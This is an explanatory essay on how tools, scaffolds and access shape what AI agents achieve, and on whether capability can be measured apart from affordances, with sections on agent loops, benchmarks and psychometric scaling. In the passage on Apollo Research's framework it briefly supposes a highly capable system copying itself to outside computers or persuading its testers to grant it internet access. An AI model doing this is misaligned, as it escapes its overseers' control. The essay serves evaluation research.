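# How tools, scaffolds and access change what an AI model can do, and whether capability and affordance can be told apart

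## Models, tools, scaffolds and access

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces, stay fixed after training. Many AI products now wrap such a model in software that can search the web, run programs, edit files or operate somebody's account. With this software, the same weights can complete work that they completed badly or not at all with text alone. People who test these systems use "capability" to mean what a model is able to do, and "affordances" to mean the tools, access, permissions, memory, computing time and anything else its surroundings give it to act with. The two terms may not refer to separate things. For example, a model with a code interpreter scores higher on arithmetic than the same model without one, but it is not obvious whether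 the interpreter has made the model more capable or only better equipped.

A model's scaffold, which many engineers call a "harness", is the software that calls the model, gives it tools and keeps a record of what has happened so far. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a web search or a file editor. The model, scaffold, tools and access together make up a system. In their survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model paired with a harness, and divide the harness's work into six jobs: turning the environment into something the model can read, choosing what goes into each prompt, running the loop, turning the model's output into operations, storing state, and checking or restricting what happens.

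### One run, step by step

A model cannot execute anything. To use a calculator, it writes a short structured request that gives the tool's name and the input values. A separate program reads the request, does the calculation and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers, describes this as a contract in which the developer specifies which operations exist and what form a request takes, and the model's output determines when each operation is called.

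*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The scaffold first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools with descriptions, a note on which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network, the current working directory and, last, the user's request. The model then produces either a message to the user or a tool call. The scaffold executes any tool call, appends the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call. That message may be the least important result, since the agent has also been changing files on the user's machine.

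Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a short example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for one file of a program.

1. The model calls the shell, a tool that runs typed commands, to run the tests. The output comes back with three failures.
2. It calls a tool that reads files, and gets the contents of the program file and the test file.
3. It edits the program file and runs the tests again. All three pass.
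4. It writes a closing message and calls no tool, which ends the run.

The operator can cap the number of rounds, and Anthropic points out that a cap of two would have stopped this run before the edit. The tests would still have been failing, even though the model, tools and task were the same.

Agent runs end a little differently in tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes testing software called Inspect. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes a basic agent whose loop runs until the model calls a special "submit" tool. If the model stops calling tools without submitting, the scaffold sends it a message to continue, because models sometimes announce a tool call without making it. The tester can also limit tokens, rounds, time or money. A run that hits its limit still gets a score, which is nearly always "incorrect" according to UK AISI's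 *Setting Limits*.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) takes its name from reasoning and acting. It used a Google model, PaLM-540B, with unchanged weights and a handful of worked examples in the prompt. The model wrote a thought, wrote an action, read the result, and repeated. For questions answered using Wikipedia, it had three actions: search, which returned the first five sentences of a page; lookup, which found the next sentence containing a given string; and finish, which gave the answer. A thought has no effect on the outside world and only adds to the text from which the model continues.

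Researchers disagree about why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains in sequential decision tasks, such as the text game AlfWorld, to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task. It finds no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions. UK AISI calls the ReAct loop the most common design in agent frameworks and recommends it as the baseline for more elaborate agents. It adds that it is surprisingly hard to tune those agents by hand to beat the baseline across varied tasks.

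### What each grant supplies

Web search gives a model facts that its training data lacked or that have changed since training, such as prices, the weather and last week's news. A browser also lets the model use online services, because it can fill in forms on web pages. The term "web search" itself covers more than one arrangement. For example, Bolin's sample tool list for Codex includes a search tool with external web access turned off.

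Code execution lets a model do exact computation and test the programs it writes. If a program fails, the model can read the error message and try again. Without an interpreter, it has to return the program untested.

Memory and compaction help an agent continue when a task is too long for its context window, the maximum number of tokens that one model call can take in and put out. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill this window. Compaction replaces the record so far with a shorter one. In Inspect, the tester has to switch compaction on, and by default it starts when the window is 90% full, according to UK AISI's documentation. Without compaction or another remedy, an agent stops when it fills its window. Anthropic uses "memory" to mean notes that the agent writes to storage outside the window and can read in a later session. A cruder method is to start again with an empty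 window and a handoff file. Anthropic's engineers used this method for long tasks with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, after finding that compaction alone was not enough.

Sub-agents are further runs that the first agent starts, each to do part of the job. They divide the work and each starts with a fresh context, but they do not necessarily add computation. In Anthropic's agent software, sub-agents' spending counts towards the same budget cap as the first agent's.

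Permissions and credentials are another sort of grant, since they compute nothing and contain no facts about the task. A permission determines whether the scaffold will carry out a call the model has written. An operator can allow every file-reading call, require a person's consent before any write, or allow only shell commands that begin with a certain word. When the scaffold refuses a call, the model gets a rejection message as the result. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A credential is a password or key that lets the system act as a particular account holder.

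A list of a system's tools is not enough to determine its limits. Codex runs its own shell tool inside a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools the user connects from elsewhere. Those tools have to enforce their own limits.

### Reach and performance

A tool can extend an AI system's reach, meaning the set of things in the world its actions can affect, or change its performance. A model without an email tool can draft a message but can't send it. With the tool, the system can send the message to a stranger, so its reach has grown. A calculator changes performance at multiplication, because the goal is still the right product but the system gets it at a different rate.

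Code execution does both at once, as a single multiplication shows. A model asked for 48,317 × 90,264, which is 4,361,285,688, will probably get it wrong if it has to reply straight away. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right without written working, but five-digit ones are beyond even frontier models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a higher limit, with frontier models scoring above 50% up to eight digits and every tested model failing at fifteen. Wrong answers can still be close. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small open models 16,991 multiplications and no tools. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% exactly right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. It lacked exactness, which one line of Python can supply.

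The clearest comparison of a model with and without the interpreter comes from *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), which tested models from 2024 and 2025 on adding pairs of numbers from one to a hundred digits long, with a hundred pairs at each length. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually wrote a short script. Without the interpreter, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were consistent with misaligned columns or a mishandled carry. With it, the remaining mistakes came from runs in which the model did not use the tool or miscopied its answer. So even on a task the tool can do perfectly, the score still depends partly on the model.

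A code interpreter that a model uses for arithmetic can also run other code. It can delete files, start a process that outlasts the conversation and, if the sandbox allows network traffic, contact a remote server. An operator who enables it for arithmetic therefore widens the system's reach without meaning to. The operator can reverse most of this by blocking the network and wiping the disk after every run, because arithmetic needs neither network access nor files saved from earlier runs. For other tasks, improving performance requires widening the system's reach. An agent can't repair a program without write access to it, or book a flight without being able to make bookings.

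### How a benchmark scores an agent

A benchmark for agents is a set of tasks, each with a starting environment and a test for success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sets out the usual vocabulary. A trial is one attempt at a task. The transcript is the record of everything the agent wrote and read, and the outcome is the state of the environment at the end. The grader is the program or person that judges the transcript or the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript with a confirmation, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source programs, the grader runs each program's own tests, and a repair passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Anthropic states that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

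Output varies from run to run, so testers run several trials and choose how to score them. A common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A stricter one is the chance that all k succeed; an agent that passes 75% of the time passes three times in a row only 42% of the time. A scaffold can also give the agent extra attempts within a run. Inspect has a setting that lets the agent continue after a wrong submission and submit again, which gives it an advantage because it learns that its answer was wrong.

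The headline score is usually the percentage of tasks passed, and the simplest comparison is subtraction: from 50% to 60% is a gain of ten percentage points. The alternative is log-odds, also called the logit, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The log-odds of a success rate are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. Unlike percentages, log-odds have no upper or lower limit. A step from 94% to 95% is about as long in log-odds as one from 50% to 55%. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues use log-odds in a 2026 analysis of scaffolds because a percentage point gained near the ceiling often represents a larger gain in underlying capability than one gained in the middle.

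Any score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. They can improve the prompt, fit the scaffold to the task, add tools, or allow more tokens and attempts. If the grader is sound, a pass shows that the system can do the task. A failure is harder to interpret, because a pass rate does not distinguish refusals and tool-use faults from problems that were too hard. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 test transcripts and found both refusals and tool-use faults. For cyber tasks, UK AISI concluded that estimating capability accurately probably requires much larger token budgets than testers commonly assume. Anthropic treats a frontier model's score of zero over many trials as most often the sign of a broken task.

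How much elicitation is enough depends on what the tester wants to know. Gundlach and colleagues recommend fixing the scaffold people will actually use if the aim is to predict ordinary performance, and running several scaffolds and keeping the best result if the aim is to find the maximum. These methods can produce different scores for the same model, and either score could reasonably be called its capability.

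### The question

Capability and affordance might be two separate dimensions. A model would then have some level of ability, its surroundings would provide some level of support, and anyone who knew both could predict how well the system would perform. Or there might be a single joint quantity that belongs to the whole system, with no good way to say how much of it comes from the model.

A model's capability may also be a function that gives its performance for each set of affordances. On this view, the answer to "how good is it at multiplication?" is a table with one score for answering immediately, another for working through written steps, and a nearly perfect score for using an interpreter. The table still describes the model, because another model would get different scores under the same conditions.

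Training models to use specific tools makes it harder to treat capability and affordance as two separate axes. Anthropic trains its models on the exact request formats of certain tools, including a shell and a file editor, and says the models call these more reliably than a custom tool that does the same job. How useful a tool is to a system therefore depends partly on which model calls it, so a list of the tools alone is not enough to judge what they add.

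The question matters in practice because the people who test a model and the people who use it seldom give it the same tools and resources. A tester has to choose a setup, such as a plain ReAct loop with a shell, half a million tokens and no internet. Customers then connect the released model to their mail and databases, write better scaffolds, and let it run for longer. If capability and affordance are separate axes, the tester can measure the model once and add an allowance for whatever comes later. If only the two combined can be measured, the test result describes a system that nobody is using. If capability is a function from affordances to performance, the tester knows a few of its values and must work out how far the others can be inferred from them.

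## Can capability be defined apart from affordances?

The most developed case for treating capability and affordances as separate axes comes from Apollo Research, a London AI safety organisation. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues ask what auditors should check before a developer connects an AI system to the internet or releases it to the public. They use "affordances" in much the sense already given, and distinguish three kinds of capability.

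- **Contextual capabilities** are the behaviours a system could exhibit right now, with its current affordances.
- **Reachable capabilities** include those, plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its current position.
- **Absolute capabilities** are the behaviours it could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it could ever obtain them.

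A chatbot whose weights are in cold storage has no contextual or reachable capability to chat, but chatting is still one of its absolute capabilities. GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, in which case six-digit addition is not one of its contextual capabilities. If it can browse the web, however, it can find a calculator app and get the sum, so six-digit addition is a reachable capability. The same applies to newer models with longer numbers.

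Sharkey and colleagues claim that a system's absolute capabilities and available affordances can vary independently. When a system gains affordances, its contextual and reachable capabilities grow, but its absolute capabilities stay constant. Conversely, a language model training on a fixed body of text can only output predictions for the current batch, so its contextual capabilities stay small while its absolute capabilities may grow a great deal. This distinction supports their proposal that auditors should review any plan to widen a system's affordances, even when the weights are old.

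The orthogonality follows from the definitions. Write C(s, a) for the set of things that system s can do with affordances a, and H for the set of all hypothetical affordances. Then:

contextual capabilities = C(s, a) for the current a

absolute capabilities = everything that appears in C(s, a) for at least one a in H

The second line does not include the current affordances, so changing them cannot change the result, and no experiment could refute this. But the absolute capabilities then depend entirely on what H contains, and the phrase "any hypothetical set" does not limit what H can contain.

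### Any hypothetical affordance

Suppose H includes a tool that forwards a question to a much stronger model and returns the reply. A weak model that can copy the question in and the reply out can then answer almost anything the stronger model can. If H includes a file with the finished answer in it, any system that can read out a file has the capability, whatever the question is. With H unrestricted, every system that can use a tool at all has nearly the same absolute capabilities. These capabilities would still be orthogonal to affordances, but only because they would hardly vary between systems, so an auditor could not use them to tell a frontier model from a toy model.

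The calculator example has a mild form of this problem, because the calculator does the adding. If GPT-4 is absolutely capable of six-digit addition because calculators exist, it is hard to see why a weak model isn't absolutely capable of whatever a stronger model would do for it. The example also makes the line between contextual and reachable capabilities look rather arbitrary. The browser is a current affordance, and the system can use it now to open a calculator page. If the developer had supplied the calculator as a tool, addition would have been contextual.

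Prompts cause a different difficulty. Sharkey and colleagues apply their terms to systems, which include standing prompts and any retrieval database (a store of text that the system looks things up in). They accept that the same weights have different absolute capabilities under different prompts. They also observe that tools usually come with prompts that teach the model how to use them, as in OpenAI's Codex. So connecting a tool usually changes the prompt, and by their account this may change the system's absolute capabilities too. They consistently class scaffolding programs under affordances and scaffolding prompts under capabilities, but giving a system a tool usually adds both a program and a prompt.

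They also expect the two axes to become correlated at high levels of capability. Thieves are more likely to steal a very capable system, and the system may be able to copy itself to outside computers or persuade its testers to give it internet access. This is less of a problem for the definition, because two quantities can be correlated and still be distinct, as height and weight are in people.

### Philosophers on ability

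Philosophers have debated a similar problem about human abilities for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses two equally well-trained tennis players to distinguish general from specific ability. One is at the service line with a racquet and a ball, and has the specific ability to serve. The other is miles from a court with no equipment, and has only the general ability. Similarly, Alfred Mele describes himself as able to golf, but not while he is in his office, which is too small for it. General ability closely resembles absolute capability, and specific ability closely resembles contextual capability.

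Clarke's *Free Will and Abilities to Act* describes Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow and wide abilities. A narrow ability is "what it takes" to do something, including the skill and the physical and psychological capacity to use it. A wide ability is a narrow ability plus the means and the opportunity. A guitarist whose only guitar is in a locked closet keeps the narrow ability to play but loses the wide one. On Vihvelin's view, two people who are internally identical and live under the same laws of nature have the same narrow abilities. For models, this would mean that two copies of the same weights, running on identical machines, have the same narrow abilities even if only one has internet access. Vihvelin's distinction is probably the best philosophical support for keeping capability and affordance apart.

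Philosophers disagree, though, about which kind of ability is more basic. Some start with general ability and define a specific ability as a general one plus an opportunity. John Maier instead starts with the options an agent has in various circumstances and defines a general ability as a pattern in those options. If Maier's order is right for models, a model's capability with particular affordances is the basic fact, and its capability without qualification is a summary of many such facts.

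On the modal analysis, a common way to define ability, someone is able to do something if they do it in some possible situation that meets a condition C. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this a template because it becomes a definition only once C is specified. Apollo's definition of absolute capability is close to this template with C left unspecified. In one popular version of the analysis, the context of conversation determines C. If thieves have stolen Jane's bike, whether she is "able to ride her bike" depends on whether the speaker is asking about her balance or her transport for this afternoon. Critics find it implausible that what a person can do should depend on what other people are interested in.

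Kittle (2022) argues in *On General and Non-General Abilities* that every general ability is partly defined by a set of hypothetical circumstances. For example, Marvin can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to one particular song, whereas Margot can do it while listening to any music. Neither can do it in silence. They have different abilities, and they keep them even when no music is playing. So an ability can be general because having it requires no present opportunity to use it. Separately, it can be more or less generic, depending on how wide a range of circumstances it covers.

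This helps with AI systems because it separates the affordances a model has now from those that are part of the description of an ability. A model can have the ability to add six-digit numbers with a calculator even while it has no calculator. As Sharkey and colleagues say, its present affordances are irrelevant to whether it has that ability. But the calculator is still part of the ability's description, and adding six-digit numbers without one is a different ability, which the model may lack.

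### Limits on the permitted affordances

Someone who wants to save absolute capability could restrict H, most obviously by banning affordances that contain the answer, and with good reason. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), consider the definition that a model can do a task if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds. They think most machine learning practitioners have this definition in mind, and that it is too weak. For example, a user might tell a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then ask for 23 + 34. The model would give the correct answer without doing the addition.

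Their remedy is to require that the model be "trying". Under some background conditions, the model must reliably succeed whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They use "trying" loosely and suggest a behavioural test for it: the output should change when something relevant changes, such as 23 becoming 24, but not when something irrelevant does, such as "+" becoming "plus". This test rules out a file with one finished answer. It doesn't rule out harder cases, such as a system with a calculator, where the sum changes with the inputs, or a weak model that forwards every question to a stronger one.

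A stricter rule would ban any tool that does the task in the model's place, but it is hard to say which tools those are. Philosophers face the same problem with dispositions such as fragility. A brick attached to a bomb that goes off when the brick is struck will break when struck, but it isn't fragile; the bomb mimics fragility. A stronger model attached to a weak one could likewise be said to mimic capability, and the rule would exclude all such mimics. Clarke points out that this is circular unless one can identify the mimics without mentioning the disposition they mimic, which is hard because there is no end to them and they may have nothing else in common. The same is true of tools. A calculator does the whole job if the task is addition, but seems fair if the task is to find the fraud in a set of accounts. Somebody has to decide which part of the task the model should do itself, much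 as an exam board decides whether candidates may bring calculators.

Testers can't simply remove all affordances and measure the bare model, because a bare language model doesn't produce text. As Harding and Sharadin describe it, the core of the model is a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for each token in its vocabulary. To get an answer from it, testers need a tokenizer, which turns text into tokens, and a procedure for choosing output tokens from the scores. Both choices affect how well the model does. Harding and Sharadin count these, along with prompts and scaffolding, as background conditions, but they say the boundary between the model and its background conditions is largely a convention. Their guideline is that a feature belongs to the model to the extent that it stays the same across all evaluations. Under this guideline, if every evaluation included a code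 interpreter, the interpreter would be part of the model.

The last option is to allow the affordances that are normal, or that a customer could plausibly supply. This is useful for a tester with a particular deployment in mind, and Harding and Sharadin allow for "deployment-specific" abilities of this sort. But absolute capabilities were meant to stay constant, and what is normal changes. A model released in 2023 would gain absolute capabilities whenever a company launched a better tool, with no change to its weights.

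So the ban on ready-made answers has a principled basis but is insufficient, and the other limits depend on what the tester wants to know. Testers can still compare models if they all state and follow the same convention, but such a convention doesn't establish that a model has a single set of absolute capabilities for them to discover. Even when H is fixed, behavioural tests can show that a behaviour is among a system's absolute capabilities but can't conclusively show that it is not, as Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge.

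Kittle would probably not be troubled by this. A reviewer objected that, if any circumstances may define an ability, a mediocre tennis player is able to beat a grand slam champion who is anaesthetised, hobbled and seriously ill. Kittle accepts that this is a genuine ability, which the mediocre player has and someone who has never held a racquet lacks, but says it is different from the ability to beat a champion. Similarly, answering a question with the answer file open is a genuine ability, though it distinguishes hardly any systems from one another. Calling it an ability does no harm as long as the description mentions the file.

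### Capability as a function

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, build the circumstances into the definition of capability. They treat a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. To measure fragility, one holds the glass fixed, varies the force of the blow and records how the chance of breaking changes. For an AI system, the corresponding quantity is

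p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as giving the correct sum; π stands for the features of the context that affect it, such as the number of digits; and θ stands for the properties of the system. The capability is the whole relationship between π and the probability of success. An average benchmark score is a poor substitute because it depends on which questions the benchmark includes.

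Voudouris and colleagues mention the availability of tools as one possible dimension of the context, along with others such as the time available for deliberation. On this reading, the same model has one curve for addition without an interpreter and another with one. The tool that calls a stronger model is no longer a problem, because it is just another setting of π. Nearly every model does well at that setting, and the curves for other settings stay the same.

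Later in the same paper, however, they write that a model with tool access has different capabilities from the same model in isolation. This moves the tool from the context (π) into the system (θ). They compare this to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is still fragile, and a tester has to be careful not to measure the glass and box together. They conclude that no choice of what to measure is universally correct, and ask only that testers say which they chose.

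Both descriptions give the same result for any test. The chance that a model adds two numbers correctly, given an interpreter, equals the chance that the model-plus-interpreter adds them correctly. But the choice of description is likely to affect what a tester does next. It makes sense to ask how the same model would do with another tool if the tool is part of the context, whereas if it is part of the system, a new tool makes a new system and the old results may not carry over.

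A function is also much harder to measure than a number. Force can be measured in newtons and digits can be counted, but tools have no common unit. Ten tools that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, even if the prompt and token budget stay fixed. Voudouris and colleagues want testers to define the relevant features of context and put them on a scale before testing starts, but they concede that AI has no mature theory of which features matter. Until there is one, a tester who has measured a model with a shell and a browser has little basis for predicting how it will do with a database and six sub-agents.

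### People with tools

Donald Norman's *Cognitive Artifacts* (1991) makes a similar distinction for people, between the system view of a tool and the personal view. From the system view, a person with a shopping list remembers more than a person without one. From the personal view, the list replaces one task with others (writing the list, remembering to take it, and reading it in the shop) without improving the person's memory.

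The personal view fits the calculator example well. GPT-4 with a browser finds a calculator page, enters the six-digit numbers and copies the result instead of adding them itself. These skills differ from addition and fail in different ways, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's copying mistakes showed. A score with a tool therefore reflects more than the ability tested without the tool, and may mostly reflect other abilities of the same model.

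In *Partners in Cognition*, Gavriel Salomon, David Perkins and Tamar Globerson distinguish effects *with* a technology, which are what people achieve while using it, from effects *of* it, which are the changes in their own abilities that remain after they stop. A pupil who writes with a program that suggests revisions may produce better essays with it, whether or not they write better on paper the following year.

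Using a tool for long usually changes a person in ways that last after the tool is gone, but it need not change a model with fixed weights. If an operator takes away the model's calculator and starts a new conversation, the model adds exactly as well as it did before using it. Notes that the agent has saved to storage can help it later, but the storage is itself an affordance that an operator can remove. Only further training would change the weights. In this respect, the line between an agent and its tools is clearer for a model than for a person.

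### What stays fixed

Those who want to keep capability and affordance separate can reply that granting a tool does not change the model's weights, so something about the model stays the same, and "capability" is a reasonable name for it. It would be odd to say that a model got better at addition because somebody installed a calculator on another computer. Harding and Sharadin reason similarly about content filters. If a filter blocks every harmful output, the deployed system loses the ability to produce such outputs, but the model keeps it.

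I think the reply is correct as far as it goes, but it has a price.

Capability can be defined apart from affordances if the definition applies only to a model's fixed weights. Sharkey and colleagues instead defined their terms for systems, including their prompts, because a model that cannot attack computers may gain that ability from a manual placed in its prompt. A definition based on the fixed weights has to count prompts as affordances.

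A model's weights fix a function from affordances to performance, since they determine, apart from chance, how the model will perform with each set of affordances. Granting a tool moves the system to a different point on that function but doesn't change the function. This is enough to separate the model from what it is given, but not to assign it a particular level of capability.

Suppose one model gets 80% of long additions right unaided and 85% with an interpreter, because it often fails to use the interpreter, while another gets 60% unaided and 99% with the interpreter. Both have fixed weights, but which is more capable at addition depends on whether the interpreter is allowed. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities are multidimensional. They call one system more capable than another based on the intuition that it has learned almost everything the other has, and more. A single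 number per model could still be a good approximation if reversals like this are rare and a given tool helps different models by about the same amount.

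## When a joint score can be split into two factors

Whether a tool helps two models "by about the same amount" depends partly on the scale used for the comparison. Let P(m, a) be the success rate of model m on a fixed set of tasks with affordances a. These rates form a table with a row for each model and a column for each set of affordances. If capability and affordance are separate factors, one number for each model and one for each set of affordances should be enough to calculate every entry in the table.

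The simplest way to combine two numbers is to add them. Performance is additively separable if there is a strictly increasing function F for which

F( P(m, a) ) = f(m) + g(a)

holds for every model and every set of affordances. Here f(m) measures the model and g(a) measures what it has to act with. F stretches or squeezes the scale of success rates without changing their order. The definition needs F because a percentage point may not be worth the same at every level. F also lets the definition cover factors that multiply, since the logarithm of a product is a sum.

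Separability would save testers a lot of work. Ten models and ten scaffolds make 100 combinations, but testers would need only 20 numbers to describe them, one for each model and one for each scaffold. Once testers knew F and the value of each scaffold, they could test a new model with one scaffold and predict its scores with the other nine.

### Conditions on the order of scores

Two people's intelligence can't be combined the way two lumps of clay can be weighed together. Psychologists used to conclude that they could only rank such properties, as Perline, Wright and Wainer recount in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published a way around this, the theory of additive conjoint measurement. It starts with only the order of the entries in a two-factor table, and gives conditions under which adding a number for each row to a number for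 each column can reproduce that order.

One condition is independence. If one model beats another with some set of affordances, it must beat it with every set, and if one set of affordances is better than another for some model, it must be better for every model. This follows from the definition, because the gap between two models on the transformed scale is f(m) − f(m′), which does not depend on a. The condition also covers ties. If one model gains exactly nothing from a tool because it can't write a valid call to it, then g is the same with and without the tool, so no other model can gain anything from it either.

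The other condition, double cancellation, involves three models and three sets of affordances. These invented scores satisfy independence but violate double cancellation:

| | No tools | Shell | Shell and browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Middling model | 25% | 45% | 70% |
| Strong model | 50% | 65% | 80% |

The weak model with a shell (30%) beats the middling model without tools (25%). If the scores are separable, the shell must be worth more than the step from the weak model to the middling one. The middling model with a shell and browser (70%) beats the strong model with only a shell (65%), so the browser must be worth more than the step from middling to strong. Together, the shell and browser must then be worth more than the step from weak to strong, so the weak model with both should beat the strong model with neither. But the weak model with both scores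 40%, and the strong model with neither scores 50%. No choice of F can therefore make the scores separable, even though every model gains from every tool and the models rank in the same order whichever tools they have.

Perline and colleagues point out that a table can meet both conditions and still not be additive. But if the table has only two models and two sets of affordances, independence is enough to make it additive.

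### The Rasch model

The Rasch model, which the mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for analysing tests, is a separable model with F chosen in advance. It sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the person's ability minus the question's difficulty.

Conjoint measurement does not specify F, so a computer can search for the increasing function that makes a table most nearly additive. Perline and colleagues compared such a search with the Rasch model on the parole records of 490 released convicts, treating nine yes-or-no facts, such as a history of car theft, as the questions. The two methods' estimates of the convicts' "ability" to complete parole correlated at 0.997. The Rasch model also passed an overall test of fit, but that test missed failures of separability. For six of the nine questions, a stricter test rejected the assumption that a question's difficulty is the same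 for people at every level of ability.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, apply the Rasch model to coding agents by splitting an agent's ability into two parts:

log-odds of success = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty

The formula has no term for how well a particular model suits a particular scaffold. It was tested on pairs of model and scaffold that were not in the data used to fit it, although that data included each model and each scaffold in other pairs. On SWE-bench Verified, the probability that a successful run had received a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one was 0.930, close to the 0.949 for a version fitted to all the data.

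This is weaker evidence for separability than it looks. A predictor that knew only how often other agents had solved each task already reached 0.852, so most of the accuracy came from knowing which tasks were hard. Ge and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the two abilities, this time predicting held-out results. The sum scored 0.939, while taking only the higher ability or only the lower each scored 0.937. If only the higher ability counts, a better scaffold does nothing for a model that already exceeds it. If only the lower counts, a better model doesn't help when the scaffold is the weaker of the two. These are very different accounts of what a scaffold does, yet all three methods predict the results about equally well. Ge and colleagues also caution that independence may stop holding as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

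Even when the Rasch model holds exactly for each task, log-odds may be the wrong scale for a benchmark's average score. Suppose that half the tasks have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty 3, and that a tool adds 1 to the ability of any model that uses it. A model of ability 0 goes from 50% to 55% with the tool, and a model of ability 1 goes from 55% to 63%. The log-odds of the average score rise by 0.20 for the first model and 0.33 for the second, although the tool adds 1 to both models' log-odds on every task. The averages are still separable, because they depend only on the sum of the model's ability and the tool's contribution, but the F that separates them is not the log-odds.

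### Which model gains more

Which of two models a tool helps more can also depend on the scale. Suppose tools raise a weak model's score from 10% to 30% and a strong model's from 80% to 95%. The weak model gains more in percentage points (20 against 15), but the strong model gains more in odds of success, which rise 4.75 times against about 3.9 times for the weak model.

| Scale | Weak model's gain | Strong model's gain | Larger gain |
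|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 15 | Weak |
| Ratio of success rates | 3.0 | 1.19 | Weak |
| Probit | 0.76 | 0.80 | Strong, barely |
| Log-odds | 1.35 | 1.56 | Strong |
| Share of errors removed | 22% | 75% | Strong |

The log-odds of the weak model rise from −2.20 to −0.85, and those of the strong model from 1.39 to 2.94. The strong model's failures fall from 20 in a hundred to 5, a drop of three quarters, while the weak model's fall only from 90 to 70. The two gains are almost equal on the probit scale, the main alternative to log-odds in test theory, which uses the bell curve instead of the logistic curve. Since both models gain and the strong one stays ahead throughout, some increasing function of the scores also makes the gains exactly equal. The same four scores can therefore support the claim that tools help weak models more, that they help strong models more, or that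 they help both equally. The choice of scale can also determine whether tools and model strength are what economists call complements.

Psychologists ran into this problem in memory experiments. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argues that a response probability is of interest only as far as it reflects an underlying theoretical quantity, so researchers must specify how the two are related before interpreting an interaction. Embretson (1996), in *Item Response Theory Models and Spurious Interaction Effects in Factorial ANOVA Designs*, similarly argues that an apparent interaction in raw test scores may disappear on a different scale.

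The purpose of a comparison sometimes determines which scale to use. A firm that earns a fixed fee for each finished job should count percentage points, and by that measure it gains more from giving tools to the weak model. Someone who wants to leave an agent unattended may care more about how long it runs between failures. Tools take the strong model from failing one task in five to failing one in twenty, while the weak model fails most tasks with or without them. But neither purpose is enough to determine which model's capability the tools increased more. That would require a theory of what the success rate measures, and the usual preference for log-odds depends on an untested theory of this kind.

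### Reversals of rank

Some interactions remain on every scale. Suppose that model A scores 50% with scaffold 1 and 70% with scaffold 2, while model B scores 60% and 65%. If some increasing function F made these scores additive, then with scaffold 1

f(A) + g(1) = F(0.50) < F(0.60) = f(B) + g(1)

and so f(A) < f(B). With scaffold 2

f(A) + g(2) = F(0.70) > F(0.65) = f(B) + g(2)

and so f(A) > f(B). Both cannot be true, so there is no such F. The argument used only the fact that F is increasing, and it therefore rules out log-odds, probits and every other scale at once. A reversal in the order of scaffolds has the same effect. If a new scaffold raises one model from 80% to 85% and lowers another from 30% to 25%, the models keep their places but the scores are not separable.

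Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call crossings of this kind "nonremovable" interactions and list "uninterpretable" among the older names for removable ones. Birnbaum (1974) writes that everyone agrees the additive model should be rejected when the order crosses, whereas an interaction without a crossing may mean only that the response scale is wrong. Reversals of rank are therefore the clearest evidence against treating capability and affordance as two separate quantities. Without a reversal, ruling out separability from the order of the scores alone requires at least three models and three sets of affordances, unless a tool makes exactly no difference to one of the models.

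But chance can easily produce a reversal in measured scores. If each model in the example attempted 100 separate tasks with each scaffold, A's five-point lead with scaffold 2 would have a standard error of about 6.6 points. Each pair would need about 700 tasks for that lead to be twice its standard error, though fewer would usually be enough if both models attempted the same tasks. A statistical test for interaction also doesn't show whether the models change order. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports a strong interaction between scaffold and model in log-odds, but such a test rejects additivity only on the log-odds scale.

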